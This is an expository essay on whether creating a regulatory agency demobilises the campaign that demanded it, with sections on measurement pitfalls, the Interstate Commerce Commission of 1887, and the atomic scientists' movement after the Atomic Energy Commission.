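# Whether creating a regulator demobilises the civil-society advocacy that demanded it

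## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments often answer a campaign for public control of an industry or a technology by creating an agency. Meyer (2003) points out in *Social Movements and Public Policy* that the American agencies for equal employment, arms control and environmental protection all arose partly in response to social movements. Scholars disagree about how such an agency affects the campaign behind it. Some hold that it quiets the campaign, and can do so even with hardly any power over the industry. Others hold that it gives campaigners a foothold inside government from which they can press for more. The disagreement matters in practice because campaigners regularly have to choose between accepting a weak agency now and holding out for a strong one.

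In an invented town, two thousand residents march against a chemical plant that they believe is poisoning the river. The council opens a River Safety Office, whose four scientists can take samples and publish reports but cannot order the plant to do anything. A year later, a second march draws three hundred people, and the plant discharges as much as before. According to the claim, the office reduced the turnout because residents saw that somebody was looking after the river and stopped protesting.

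At least three things could have happened in that town. First, the residents may have stopped worrying. Murray Edelman, a political scientist, used the term symbolic reassurance for the calming effect of an official act that signals a threat is under control, regardless of what the act achieves. Second, the residents may be as worried as before but stay at home because marching now seems unnecessary or because the office's complaint form looks like an easier way to be heard. Third, the River Defence League, which organised the march, may have changed. It may have shrunk, or it may have kept its members and money but switched from marching to commenting on the office's reports.

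The claim has three versions: the public stops worrying, the participants stop acting, or the organisations shrink or change their work. Each needs different evidence. An opinion poll can show whether residents still care about the river but not whether they do anything about it, while a head count at a march shows how many people turned out but not how many others still care. Strictly, demobilisation means that people do less for a cause (protesting, joining, giving, lobbying), not that they agree with it less. People may stop acting because they are less worried, but they can also stop while still alarmed.

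The claim also differs from a complaint often made alongside it, which is about what firms gain from regulation. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that weak regulation of artificial intelligence could do as much harm as none, because it would legitimise the industry's conduct. That argument could be right even if campaigners remained as active as before.

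### Crowds and organisations

Mass participation is activity by ordinary supporters, such as marches, petitions, local meetings and letters. Organised advocacy is the work of standing groups with staff, budgets, lobbyists or lawyers. One can fall while the other grows, as might be expected after a movement's peak. In Meyer's account, most people who leave then move to a more urgent or promising issue or take a break from politics, while the organisations that activists built at the peak generally survive.

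People have long disagreed about whether the survivors continue the movement or replace it. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, whose *Poor People's Movements* Meyer discusses, told organisers that building organisations weakened the disruption that had won concessions for the poor. Mongiello's *Powerless In Movement* (2016) describes the same dispute among present-day activists. Some see a large national organisation as a path to power, while others see it as a path to co-optation, in which an institution draws in a movement's leaders so that they stop pressing it from outside.

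Organisations can grow alongside an agency, as American labour unions did. In 1935 Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, which set up a board to hear complaints of unfair labour practices. Meyer and Laschever (2014), in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, report that the two rival union federations both gained members and power after that year. The same Act protected the right to organise, so this growth cannot all be attributed to the board. Still, the case is evidence against the claim that every agency shrinks the organisations that wanted it.

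Meyer and Laschever list five routes by which a movement enters ordinary politics: its members take office, politicians adopt its ideas, legislatures pass its laws, governments create agencies for its concerns, and its own groups become professional lobbies. Moderates, who can accept small gains, tend to move into institutional politics, while radicals lose influence and allies. A movement's budgets can therefore remain healthy even after it has lost the people who joined its street protests.

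Supporters can also change how they participate. American agencies publish draft rules and invite comments, and a few drafts attract thousands or even millions. In *Public Pressure*, Devin Judge-Lord traced comments back to pressure-group campaigns with text-matching methods like those used to detect plagiarism, and found that public interest organisations had mobilised most of the comments. A supporter who once marched may now send the agency a form letter. A historian who counts only marches would record that supporter as lost, though a form letter may not be worth as much as a march.

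### What a new body may do

Agencies differ widely in what they can make others do. The weakest can only study a problem by gathering data, running tests and publishing the results. An advisory agency can also recommend action, but ministers and firms are free to ignore it. A mediating agency can bring the two sides of a dispute together and propose a settlement, but either side may refuse it. The remaining powers are much stronger because they are binding. An agency that sets standards writes rules with legal force. A licensing agency can stop a firm from acting until the firm satisfies it, and an agency that can punish may fine, sue or shut down those who disobey.

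A body without decision powers is an agency that can study, advise, test or mediate but cannot issue binding orders, set standards or punish. The distinction is less clear in practice. Advice is effectively binding when a funder makes it a condition of grants, and a strong statute has little effect when officials decline to use it. Meyer and Laschever describe how the labour board continued to exist but became hostile to unions under some presidents' appointees. Legislatures also add powers later, so an agency's place on the scale needs a date showing when it applied.

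These weak bodies matter most for testing the claim. If a campaign goes quiet after a strong regulator arrives, the regulator may have fixed the problem, which would explain the quiet without a theory of reassurance. Success is a less likely explanation when the new body has no power to decide anything, though firms sometimes clean up on their own for fear of a stronger law.

William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups, which Meyer summarises, distinguished two kinds of success: official acceptance as a legitimate voice, and policy gains. A body without decision-making powers gives a movement much of that acceptance but few policy gains. Meyer thinks a partial concession can be enough to weaken a movement, because the groups in a coalition want different things and a reform that satisfies some of them splits it. A government can therefore make further mobilisation much harder without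 satisfying even the largest part of the movement.

### Why a fall after the agency proves little

Governments usually create agencies when protest is at its height, and protest is then likely to fall whether or not the agency has any effect. Anthony Downs gave a general account of such declines, the issue-attention cycle, in which public interest rises and then fades while the problem remains. But the difficulty doesn't depend on any theory of attention. Campbell (1969) shows in *Reforms as Experiments* that in any series of numbers that varies, even by pure chance, the value after the highest so far will on average be lower.

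The size of the expected drop depends on how closely one year resembles the next. Suppose protests vary around a steady average of 100 a year, the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.5, and this year had 200 protests. The best simple forecast for next year is the average plus half of this year's excess, which is 150. Protests would therefore be expected to fall by a quarter even if creating the regulator had no effect.

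A second invented example shows how this affects the evidence. Two states, A and B, have similar movements, but only State A opens an agency, at the end of year 4.

| Protests in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A (agency after year 4) | 40 | 70 | 130 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 |
| State B (no agency) | 38 | 74 | 126 | 190 | 114 | 76 | 57 |

Protest in State A fell by 70 per cent within three years of the agency's creation, but this alone is not evidence for the claim, because protest in State B fell by 70 per cent too. The size and direction of the change also depend on the baseline. State A's figure for year 5 is 40 per cent below year 4 but 9 per cent above the average of the four years before the agency (110). A steeper fall in State A than in State B would count in favour of the claim. For example, if State A had dropped straight to 60 in year 5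 while State B stood at 114, State A would have had about 60 fewer protests than the 120 expected at State B's rate of decline.

Real data are messier, and the standard illustration comes from traffic policing. In December 1955, after a year with 324 road deaths, the governor of Connecticut ordered the suspension of every convicted speeder's licence. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and he declared the programme a success. Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, checked four neighbouring states and found that death rates had fallen in all of them that year, and by more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut. That comparison alone would greatly weaken the governor's case. But they followed the figures to 1959 and found that Connecticut's rate kept falling while Rhode Island's rose. They concluded that the crackdown may have worked but that the evidence did not prove it. Similarly,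 a one-year fall in protest after an agency is created is weak evidence for the claim, and a similar fall elsewhere in the same year does not fully refute it.

Campbell and Ross warn that the crackdown may also have slowed drivers across the state line, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. Similarly, a national agency may calm campaigners in places and on issues that it doesn't cover.

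Several other rival explanations, causes besides the new agency that could account for a movement's decline or growth, come up again and again:

- Activists tire. Campbell's checklist of nine threats to a before-and-after comparison includes fatigue, along with any outside event that happens to fall between the two measurements.
- Other causes compete for the same people and the same donors.
- The problem may have shrunk, or shrunk for the people who were marching. When the United States ended the military draft in 1972, the movement against the Vietnam war lost some of its keenest recruits, who, as Meyer tells it, had feared for their own lives as well as opposing the war.
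- The counting may have changed. Campbell and Ross cite Prussia, where recorded suicides jumped by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from the local police.
- Protest may be losing force across the board. Mongiello suspects that the decline in American movements' influence since the 1960s is a lasting trend rather than the trough of a cycle.

Growth can mislead in the same way. If organisations founded at the peak tend to survive whether or not an agency is created, the fact that a lobby is flourishing ten years after an agency opened is poor evidence that the agency helped it.

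The best remedy is to find regulations whose timing has little to do with the level of protest. Limardi, Loper and Volle (2025), in *Climate Regulation and Civil Society Activism*, tried this with climate rules that governments in 78 countries issued by executive action, at irregular times that campaigners could hardly foresee. This approach isn't available for the famous agencies. Researchers can instead use a longer data series, compare a similar movement that got no agency, and examine the order of events closely.

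### What to count

Six indicators serve for every case. None is reliable alone, and each goes wrong in its own way.

| Indicator | What it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | People who join or renew in standing groups | A member may do nothing beyond paying a yearly fee |
| Money | Donations, grants and budgets | One large grant can hide the loss of thousands of small donors |
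| Events | Marches, meetings, petitions, letters, comments to agencies | Newspapers report dramatic events and miss dull ones |
| Salience | How prominent an issue is in the news or in people's list of important problems | A war or a recession can push an issue down the list while worry about it stays put |
| Bills demanded | The laws that campaigners ask for, and how strong they are | Demands also stop when legislators have met them |
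| Staff movement | Campaigners who take posts in the agency | The same move can strengthen the agency and weaken the movement |

Salience helps show whether the public has stopped worrying, events and membership mostly help show whether participants have stopped acting, and the other three measures concern the organisations. Mongiello uses records of this kind (nonprofit tax filings, news reports of protests and congressional hearings) and finds that the news reports can mislead. Policing policies reduced confrontations between police and protesters, which made movements less visible, so a newspaper count could fall even if the number of protests held steady.

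Staff movement is the hardest to interpret. Meyer describes how American authorities took up the feminist campaign against rape, recast it as a matter of public safety, and employed activists as service workers, after which organisers found it harder to mobilise. But he also describes agencies as habitats where people who share a movement's concerns can keep working inside government after mass protest has faded. Whether an appointment weakens a movement or sustains its work depends on what the person then does and on who remains outside government to apply pressure.

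There is less evidence for older cases. Nobody polled American farmers about railroads in 1887, so researchers have to infer opinion from newspapers, petitions and the bills before Congress.

### Which cases, and why these

The six historical cases differ in the power of the new body. The Environmental Protection Agency could enforce pollution standards almost from the start, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate and conciliate but not sue when it began in 1965, and the genetic engineering committee of 1974 was advisory. The cases also differ in what followed. In India, the mass protests had ended years before the anti-corruption agency had any members, so it is hard to argue that the agency caused them to end.

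Variety among the cases helps show how an agency might demobilise a campaign. It also helps in finding exceptions, and one well-documented movement that grew stronger after its agency opened would be enough to refute the claim that agencies always demobilise the movements that demanded them. The cases cannot show how often demobilisation happens, because they are well-known cases with good records rather than a random sample, and they exclude campaigns that ended without winning an agency. If four of the six campaigns demobilised, it would not follow that two-thirds of all campaigns do.

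Five of the six are American, which matters because Meyer and Laschever regard the American system as unusually likely to produce movements and then absorb them, since it is fairly open to organised groups but slow to give them what they want. The kind of movement may matter too. Meyer suggests that middle-class movements for peace or the environment mobilise mostly when government excludes them, while movements of people who share a race or a gender tend to mobilise when government includes them. If he is right, creating an agency should demobilise the campaigns over nuclear weapons and pollution and mobilise the one over job discrimination. The effects of the bodies for advanced AI are harder to judge because the bodies were created since 2023 and have existed for about three years, whereas Gamson followed his protest groups for fifteen years after their peak.

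## Railroads: the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887

The Interstate Commerce Commission was the first agency the American federal government created to regulate an industry. The record is fairly good for so old a case, and most of it indicates that the Commission did not satisfy the public. But writers on regulation often quote a private letter of 1892 in which a railroad lawyer told a client that the Commission satisfied the public while hardly supervising anything.

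### What the campaign asked for

Railroads competed for traffic between large cities but had a monopoly in most small towns, and they charged high rates in the towns to make up for low ones between the cities. A farmer might therefore pay more to send wheat a hundred miles than a merchant paid to send it five hundred. Merchants, in turn, objected to rebates, secret refunds that let favoured customers such as Standard Oil undersell their rivals. *The Rise of the Interstate Commerce Commission* (Yale Law Journal, 1915) described rail charges as an important part of what most people paid for food. The prosperity of farmers, ranchers, planters and manufacturers also depended on these charges.

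Farmers won their first railroad laws from the states. Members of Congress had introduced bills for federal regulation since the 1870s, and the case for a federal law became more pressing in October 1886, when the Supreme Court struck down state regulation of journeys that crossed state lines. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) names farmers and equally dissatisfied commercial shippers (businesses that sent goods by rail) as the political force behind the federal Act.

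Congress considered two designs. John Reagan of Texas, who led the push for regulation in the House, wanted flat prohibitions that shippers could enforce in the ordinary courts. He distrusted commissions because he expected the railroads to control them. The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce, under Shelby Cullom of Illinois, put more faith in publicity. In its January 1886 report, the committee called publicity the best remedy for unjust discrimination and recommended a national commission to enforce the new law.

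The Act of February 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates, made railroads publish them, and prohibited special terms for favoured customers. It also banned pools, which were agreements among railroads to share traffic or income. Railroads could no longer charge more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. A five-member commission could investigate complaints and order a railroad to stop breaking the law, but if the railroad refused, the Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order. The Act did not expressly give the Commission power to set rates.

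The Commission began in a way that could have calmed the public. President Cleveland appointed Thomas Cooley, a respected judge, and other prominent men as the first commissioners. In their first annual report, the commissioners wrote that some of the most notorious evils of the railway service had almost ceased to exist. The report interested governments abroad, and the New Zealand Government's *Railway Rates, Etc., United States of America* reprinted it, along with the Act, for that country's parliament in 1888.

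### How the courts took the power away

For its first ten years the Commission acted as if it could set rates. When it found a charge unreasonable, it named a lower one and ordered the railroad not to exceed it. It reasoned that the power to condemn a rate must include the power to say what a fair rate would be.

The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in May 1897, in the Maximum Rate Case. It held that deciding whether an existing rate is reasonable resembles what a judge does, while setting a future rate is a kind of lawmaking. Congress could give a commission the power to set future rates, but only in plain words, which the Act did not contain. If the Commission condemned a rate of 60 cents per hundred pounds, the railroad could then charge 59 cents, and the shipper would have to file a new complaint.

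A second decision, in November 1897, weakened the rule on short hauls. Shippers in Troy, Alabama, paid more than shippers in Montgomery, which lay farther along the line. The Court decided that the rule did not apply because competition between railroads at Montgomery made conditions there different. Railroads usually charged less to the farther city because they faced competition there, so this exception removed most of the rule. Justice Harlan, dissenting, wrote that the Court's rulings had left the Commission with power to make reports and issue protests but no authority to do anything effective.

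Railroads had been winning such cases for years. Huntington lists three earlier ones, starting in 1892, and concludes that railroads and courts together severely hampered the Commission for two decades. In a statement that the Railroad Gazette printed on 28 May 1897, the commissioners opposed any bill to legalise pools until Congress gave the Commission "the power in fact which it is supposed to have". Between 1897 and 1906 the Commission was close to being a body without decision powers over rates, which makes those nine years the most useful part of the case.

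### The Olney letter

Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, asked Richard Olney, a Boston railroad lawyer, whether the industry could get rid of the Commission. Olney replied on 28 December 1892 that it would be unwise to try. He thought the attempt would probably fail, and that if the railroads argued that the Commission was useless, Congress would probably give it the power it lacked. He also thought the Commission was worth keeping, because it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to adopt the railroads' view more and more as it aged, and to protect them from hasty laws.

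The letter circulates in versions with slightly different wording but the same meaning. A June 1973 essay in The New York Review of Books quotes it at length, dates it to 1894 and describes Olney as the newly appointed attorney general, but he wrote it before he took that office in March 1893. The essay's text has a barrier between "business corporations" and the people, where the version Huntington took from a 1938 book has "railroad corporations".

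Olney wrote more than four years before the Maximum Rate Case, when the Commission still claimed the power to set rates, yet he already considered its supervision nominal. Seven weeks before he wrote, more than a million Americans had voted for a presidential candidate whose party wanted the government to own the railroads, so the Commission had plainly not satisfied the popular clamour. The letter does show that a well-placed railroad lawyer expected a weak commission to calm the public and advised his client to count on it.

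### Two theories of why supporters leave

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the fullest account of how a regulator loses its supporters in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which divides an agency's life into four stages. In gestation, which may last twenty years or more, distress over a problem builds until organised groups force a law through the legislature. In youth the agency is energetic, but its aims are vague, its powers are untested, and the industry has experienced lawyers. In maturity it stops fighting the industry and adjusts to it, settling into routine and precedent. In old age it mainly protects the industry's existing arrangements, until a scandal or an emergency produces a new demand for reform. The last two stages describe capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

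Supporters leave at the beginning of youth, almost as soon as the law passes. Bernstein gave two reasons: administration is undramatic, and people assume that the agency will now protect them. Without supporters, the young agency faces the industry alone, and its later decline follows from that. (Paul Sabatier later revised the theory to allow for supporters who stay organised.)

Murray Edelman thought the second reason needed its own theory, and he offered one in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960). He preferred the word "quiescence" to "apathy" because an observer can see that a group has gone quiet but not why. It may not care, may think protest is futile, or may have got what it wanted. Edelman was interested in the last case, and he distinguished two things a group might want. One is resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, such as a lower freight bill. The other is symbols,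 meaning signs that somebody has suppressed a threat. A new railroad commission can satisfy the desire for symbols without changing anybody's freight bill.

Edelman linked the two interests to two kinds of group, which he called Pattern A and Pattern B. Econlib, an economics website, quotes his descriptions of them from the 1964 book in which he developed the argument.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
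|---|---|---|
| Size | Relatively small | Relatively large |
| Organisation | High | Little organisation for purposeful action |
| Information | Precise | Distorted and inexact |
| What the group responds to | Specific, tangible resources | Symbols that suggest a threat is under control |
| Usual result | An effective pursuit of those resources | Few tangible gains, and quiescence |

His account of how an official act leads to quiescence runs roughly as follows.

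1. Many people fear something that they cannot deal with individually and do not understand well, such as the power of a monopoly.
2. The government passes a law or opens an agency. The provisions that change least receive the most publicity.
3. People cannot easily check the results and are eager to believe that somebody is protecting them, so they take the act as proof that the danger has passed.
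4. They stop pressing, and show little sign of noticing when the promised benefits fail to arrive.
5. Organised groups, which follow the details, then obtain more than they could have obtained if the law had not existed.

Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, gave the example of electricity prices. He argued that if private companies raised their rates whenever they liked, customers would protest on a huge scale and demand public ownership, yet few complain when a state commission approves the same increases. He thought such symbols were most powerful when they came from officials who believed in them. But he held that symbols do not work where a policy's effects are plain, as when people ask for a traffic light and know whether they have got one.

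Edelman defines Pattern B partly by quiescence, so a defender of his theory could move any group that kept protesting into Pattern A and never be wrong. The theory can be tested only if groups are sorted by size, organisation and information before checking whether they kept protesting. On those criteria, commercial shippers belong in Pattern A, since they were businesses that knew their freight rates to the cent. Consumers who paid for rail transport through the price of bread belong in Pattern B. Farmers are a mixed case because they were very numerous but also well informed about what the railroad charged them and, by 1890, well organised.

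### Who went quiet, and when

Farmers' demands became more radical after the Act. The Grange, the farmers' society behind many of the state laws of the 1870s, had lost most of its members by 1880, so the Commission cannot have caused that decline. Its successors, the Farmers' Alliances, grew in the years after 1887. At a meeting in Ocala, Florida, in December 1890, their delegates demanded strict public control of the railroads, and public ownership if control did not end the abuses. In July 1892 the People's Party, or Populists, called for government ownership without that condition.

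Reformers even drew some of their evidence from the Commission's work. In August 1891 an article in The Arena, a reform magazine, argued for national ownership of the railways and quoted the Commission's latest report on rates in support. An agency that cannot stop an abuse can still document it, and campaigners can use that record to demand stronger measures. Neither Bernstein nor Edelman gave this possibility much attention.

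The Commission's failures alone do not explain the rise of the Populists. Falling crop prices, debt and scarce money also drew farmers into the party, and would have done so even if Congress had never passed the Act. It is impossible to tell how large the movement would have been without the Commission, because there is no comparable country that lacked one. But the theories predict that a movement will ask for less after the agency opens, and this one went from asking for government supervision of the railroads to asking for government ownership within about five years.

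Mass participation did fall later. In 1896, nine years after the Act, the Populists backed the Democratic candidate for president, William Jennings Bryan. He lost, and the Populist Party soon declined as farm prices recovered. The Commission was losing its cases in the Supreme Court at the time. Electoral defeat, absorption by the Democrats and better farm prices explain the fall in participation more simply than faith in the Commission does.

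Shippers kept campaigning, and from 1900 Edward Bacon, a Milwaukee grain merchant, brought them together in national conventions to demand that Congress give the Commission power over rates. Huntington attributes the Hepburn Act of 1906 to farmers and shippers, vigorously supported by President Theodore Roosevelt. The Act gave the Commission power to set maximum future rates, enlarged it, widened its jurisdiction and stopped railroads from owning the products they carried. Congress added to the Commission's powers in five more statutes between 1910 and 1914. Olney had warned Perkins that attacking the Commission might strengthen it, and the railroads' victories in court eventually had much the same effect.

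The Court denied the Commission power over rates in 1897, and Congress took nine years to grant it. This delay is the best evidence that the Commission's existence somewhat reassured the public, since a senator could tell his constituents that the country already had a railroad commission. However, the railroads had many allies in the Senate, and their influence would explain the delay just as well. The shippers' persistence also fits Edelman's theory, since he did not expect symbols to satisfy organised groups with a tangible stake.

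The remaining group is the unorganised public, to which his theory most clearly applies. Huntington describes widespread indignation at railroad practices before 1887. Whether it subsided afterwards is unknown, because nobody was conducting polls and these people had no organisation whose membership or budget a historian could follow. Consumers may have felt reassured, or they may never have had much to do with the campaign.

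The New York Review of Books essay describes a later case, the campaign for the Wholesome Meat Act of 1967, which Ralph Nader and a few allies fought mainly through newspapers and television. The largest meat companies accepted a compromise bill, the president signed it, and the press soon lost interest. The essay argues that the reformers thereby lost their only means of pressure, while the industry kept all its influence over Congress and the Department of Agriculture. Railroad shippers did not need continuous press coverage, because they saw what they were paying on every freight bill.

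Shippers finally became less politically active after the First World War, mainly, Huntington argues, because the Commission had by then done much of what they wanted. Its vigorous use of the new powers had ended the worst discrimination and convinced the railroads to accept regulation. The growth of cities also weakened the farm groups, and the presidents of the 1920s did not favour strict regulation. Farmers still remained active, and in 1925 Congress passed a resolution telling the Commission to give farm products the lowest lawful rates that would still keep the railroads running properly.

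After losing its old allies, the Commission turned to the railroads for support. By the late 1930s and 1940s railroad associations were praising it in terms that Huntington calls "almost effusive", and he blamed its marasmus, or wasting away, on its dependence on a declining industry. This looks much like capture, and like the old age that Olney and Bernstein both described, but the order of events is different. In Bernstein's theory the agency fails because its supporters leave, whereas in Huntington's history they stayed for about thirty years and left only after the agency had grown strong and largely succeeded.

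Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, helps to explain the timing by arguing that an agency's policy settles when presidents take little interest in it, court precedents are clear, and public opinion and the balance among interest groups are stable. In the Commission's first two decades the courts were still deciding what it could do, the farm movement rose and collapsed, and a president finally took up the issue. Conditions were much calmer by the 1920s. Weingast also argues that congressional committees rarely hold hearings on an agency that already pleases their active constituents, so a quiet period may mean that organised groups are content with their arrangement rather than that they have given up.

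### Did the railroads want it?

This assumes that farmers and shippers demanded the Commission. The historian Gabriel Kolko disputed that in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965). Railroads in the 1870s and 1880s suffered from rate wars and falling profits. They formed private pools to stop the price-cutting, but the pools kept collapsing because members cheated with secret discounts. The shrewder railroad leaders therefore wanted the federal government to hold every company to an agreed price. If Kolko was right, the Commission suited the railroads from the start, so they had no need to capture it later.

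There is some evidence that railroads themselves wanted federal regulation. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history that follows Kolko closely, quotes a contemporary statement that railroad managers generally saw a government-sanctioned confederation of railroads as the only practicable remedy for unjust rates. A ban on rebates also suited companies that were tired of paying them. Kolko did not deny that shippers were active, but he thought they were divided and often conservative, and that the railroads could always find some group of shippers to speak for them.

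The Act Congress passed is hard to reconcile with his argument. It prohibited pools, which the railroads most wanted the government to legalise. Leland Stanford, a railroad magnate who sat in the Senate, opposed the whole bill, and railroads then spent years fighting the Commission in court. Historians who emphasise the shippers' role can point to merchants as well as farmers. Lee Benson's *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955) gives the leading role to New York merchants, who had pushed their state to hold a public inquiry into railroad practices in 1879. Even the Mises Institute's history reports that independent oil producers in western Pennsylvania were behind a federal bill to outlaw rebates as early as 1876.

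*Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* tests Kolko's case only on business support for the Act of 1887, and with good reason. The Commission created new vested interests, so what a railroad wanted from it afterwards does not reveal what the railroad had wanted before. By the same reasoning, the industry's praise in the 1940s tells us almost nothing about 1887, and Olney's advice in 1892 to make use of the Commission shows only that he had found a use for it. Bradley and Donway, in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*, go further and call Kolko's work bad theory and bad history. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, describes three decades of often peevish debate over Kolko's book and judges that the book did not fully explain the Commission's origins.

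Some railroad leaders probably wanted federal regulation, but of a kind that Congress refused to give them, and farmers and shippers probably supplied most of the pressure for a law. It is less clear that the farmers and shippers wanted an agency. Reagan, who led the campaign in the House, had asked for prohibitions and thought a commission would be a mistake, but the Senate insisted on one. Many farmers therefore got an agency they had not asked for and had some reason to distrust, which may partly explain why it did so little to calm them.

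## Nuclear weapons: the agencies of 1946 and 1961 and the test ban treaty

Unlike many farmers in the railroad campaign, the American scientists who built the atomic bomb asked for an agency. They wanted a civilian body to control nuclear energy, and Congress created one within a year. A second and much larger campaign, against nuclear weapons testing, was still growing when Congress created a far weaker agency in 1961. Two years later, a treaty met part of that campaign's demand. Both campaigns then shrank, but neither decline closely followed the opening of the agency.

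### The scientists and their commission

In October 1945 the War Department sent Congress the May-Johnson bill, which many scientists thought would put nuclear research under permanent military control. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), an undergraduate thesis that draws on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, describes their response. Within four weeks, scientists from every major laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had met in Washington to found what became the Federation of American Scientists. Most were young and had no political experience. They lectured, lobbied and spoke on the radio, and by December they had largely defeated the bill. In August 1946 President Truman signed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which created the Atomic Energy Commission under five civilians.

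The Commission owned the country's fissionable material, ran the plants that produced it, and manufactured the bombs. The scientists had therefore won civilian control, but not a reduction in weapons. They had wanted an international authority over atomic energy even more. The United Nations began discussing one in 1946 but was deadlocked within a few years.

Membership figures for the Federation of American Scientists are incomplete. Its *Our History* gives a membership of nearly 2,500 by 1948 but no 1946 figure for comparison. In February 1948 the executive secretary wondered in the Federation's *Newsletter* (1948) whether there was still a real need for an active Federation, and mentioned that the Washington office consisted of himself and one secretary. The encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* puts the Federation's lowest point at 1969.

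| Date | Condition of the Federation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 1946 | Spent $23,368 | Drueding |
| September 1946 | Owed $10,000 | Drueding |
| 1948 | Nearly 2,500 members | Federation of American Scientists |
| 1969 | Budget of about $7,000, mostly volunteer staff | Federation of American Scientists |
| 1970 to 1974 | Membership grew by 450 per cent | *Federation of American Scientists* |

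The Federation was spending about $35,000 a year in 1946, so its 1969 budget was 80 per cent smaller even before adjusting for inflation. But the Federation was already in debt when the Commission took over from the army in January 1947, so the Commission's work cannot have caused its first money troubles.

Donors had not lost interest either. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a separate group under Albert Einstein, raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal in the spring of 1946, but its tax status prevented it from paying for the Federation's lobbying. In November, three months after Truman signed the Act, the Committee opened a campaign for $1,000,000 to inform the public about atomic energy, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). It stopped raising money in June 1948, when it still had at least 15,000 donors. Its members could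 no longer agree on what to advocate. Some wanted a world government, others wanted to be patient with the United Nations, and the chemist Harold Urey was considering an alliance of democracies. Drueding reports that the fundraiser thought it wrong, or at least useless, to ask for money without a clear position.

### Who went inside

Most of the people who took the Commission's senior posts had not led the campaign, which is evidence against the idea that the Commission co-opted the movement. David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Only one of the other four commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a scientist. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the Commission's main advisory committee, whose members included James Conant and Enrico Fermi. Drueding names all three among the senior scientists who already had influence with the government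 and took no part in the movement.

Ordinary members did return to government work in large numbers. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, later joked that after about six months of freedom "their feet began to itch", and that nearly all of them came back because the research was so exciting. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, reproduces the remark in a passage whose author objects that only a minority had a free choice. By then the government was paying for much of American physics. Dependence on government money might quiet a movement more thoroughly than a few senior appointments, though this money came from military and civilian research programmes generally and not from the Commission alone.

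Working at a laboratory financed by the Commission did not necessarily end a scientist's activism. William Higinbotham, a founder of the Federation, had moved to one such laboratory, Brookhaven. In May 1949 he came to Washington to help the Federation defend the Commission after Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of mismanagement and demanded his resignation. The Federation of American Scientists (1949) told its members that the attack was comparable in importance to the fight over the McMahon bill. At least seven chapters held meetings to organise letter-writing, and a Washington newspaper reported that the telegrams reaching Congress read much like those of 1946.

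The scientists were acting as the Commission's constituency, the organised supporters whom Marver Bernstein expected a young agency to lose. But their support came late. The trouble had begun when members of Congress discovered communists among the students who held the Commission's fellowships. Lilienthal at first refused to impose loyalty tests on students doing non-secret research, then gave way, and the Federation admitted that he had received almost no support from scientists when he needed it. Three years after the Act, the movement could still mobilise for the Commission in an emergency but was not watching it closely.

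### Why the scientists' movement faded

The Cold War probably did more harm to the movement than the Commission did. An early 1950s article in Physics Today reported that local chapters of the Federation had disbanded. It blamed the hardening political situation, public resentment of physicists for their part in the horrors of war, and suspicion of their loyalty after two atomic spy cases.

The suspicion had started earlier. In the summer of 1946 the movement's public education committee dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, and FBI documents indicate that it wanted to remove a possible communist influence. In March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities targeted Edward Condon, a prominent supporter of the movement. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, describes this as the start of the most public political attack on a scientist in the Cold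 War up to that time. By 1949 some activists were scolding one another for speaking on matters outside their scientific competence.

These investigations were partly tied to the creation of the regulator, since the Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate anyone the Commission employed. A physicist who wanted to work in the field therefore had to satisfy the agency the movement had successfully campaigned for. To that extent, the law may have discouraged activism by making it risky rather than by reassuring activists.

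The world-government movement is a useful comparison because it shared much of the scientists' agenda but won no agency. Weigel (1987), in *A Long March*, reports that the United World Federalists, founded in 1947, had 659 chapters and 40,000 paying members by 1949. Seventeen state legislatures had endorsed world government, but sixteen had withdrawn their endorsement by 1951. The Federalists soon lost their leading position in the peace movement, as the scientists did, which suggests a common cause, such as the Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Korean War of 1950. Such a cause does not explain why the scientists were already struggling by 1947 or 1948, while the Federalists were still recruiting. The Act may account for some of the difference, because it settled the scientists' most winnable issue and left them with one that divided them. In that case, the scientists' movement would have lost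 direction because it had won something real, not because an empty victory had reassured the public.

### The campaign against testing

The next campaign drew on public fear of fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and made Japanese fishermen ill. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, which is radioactive and collects in bone, began to appear in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a full-blown scare over fallout.

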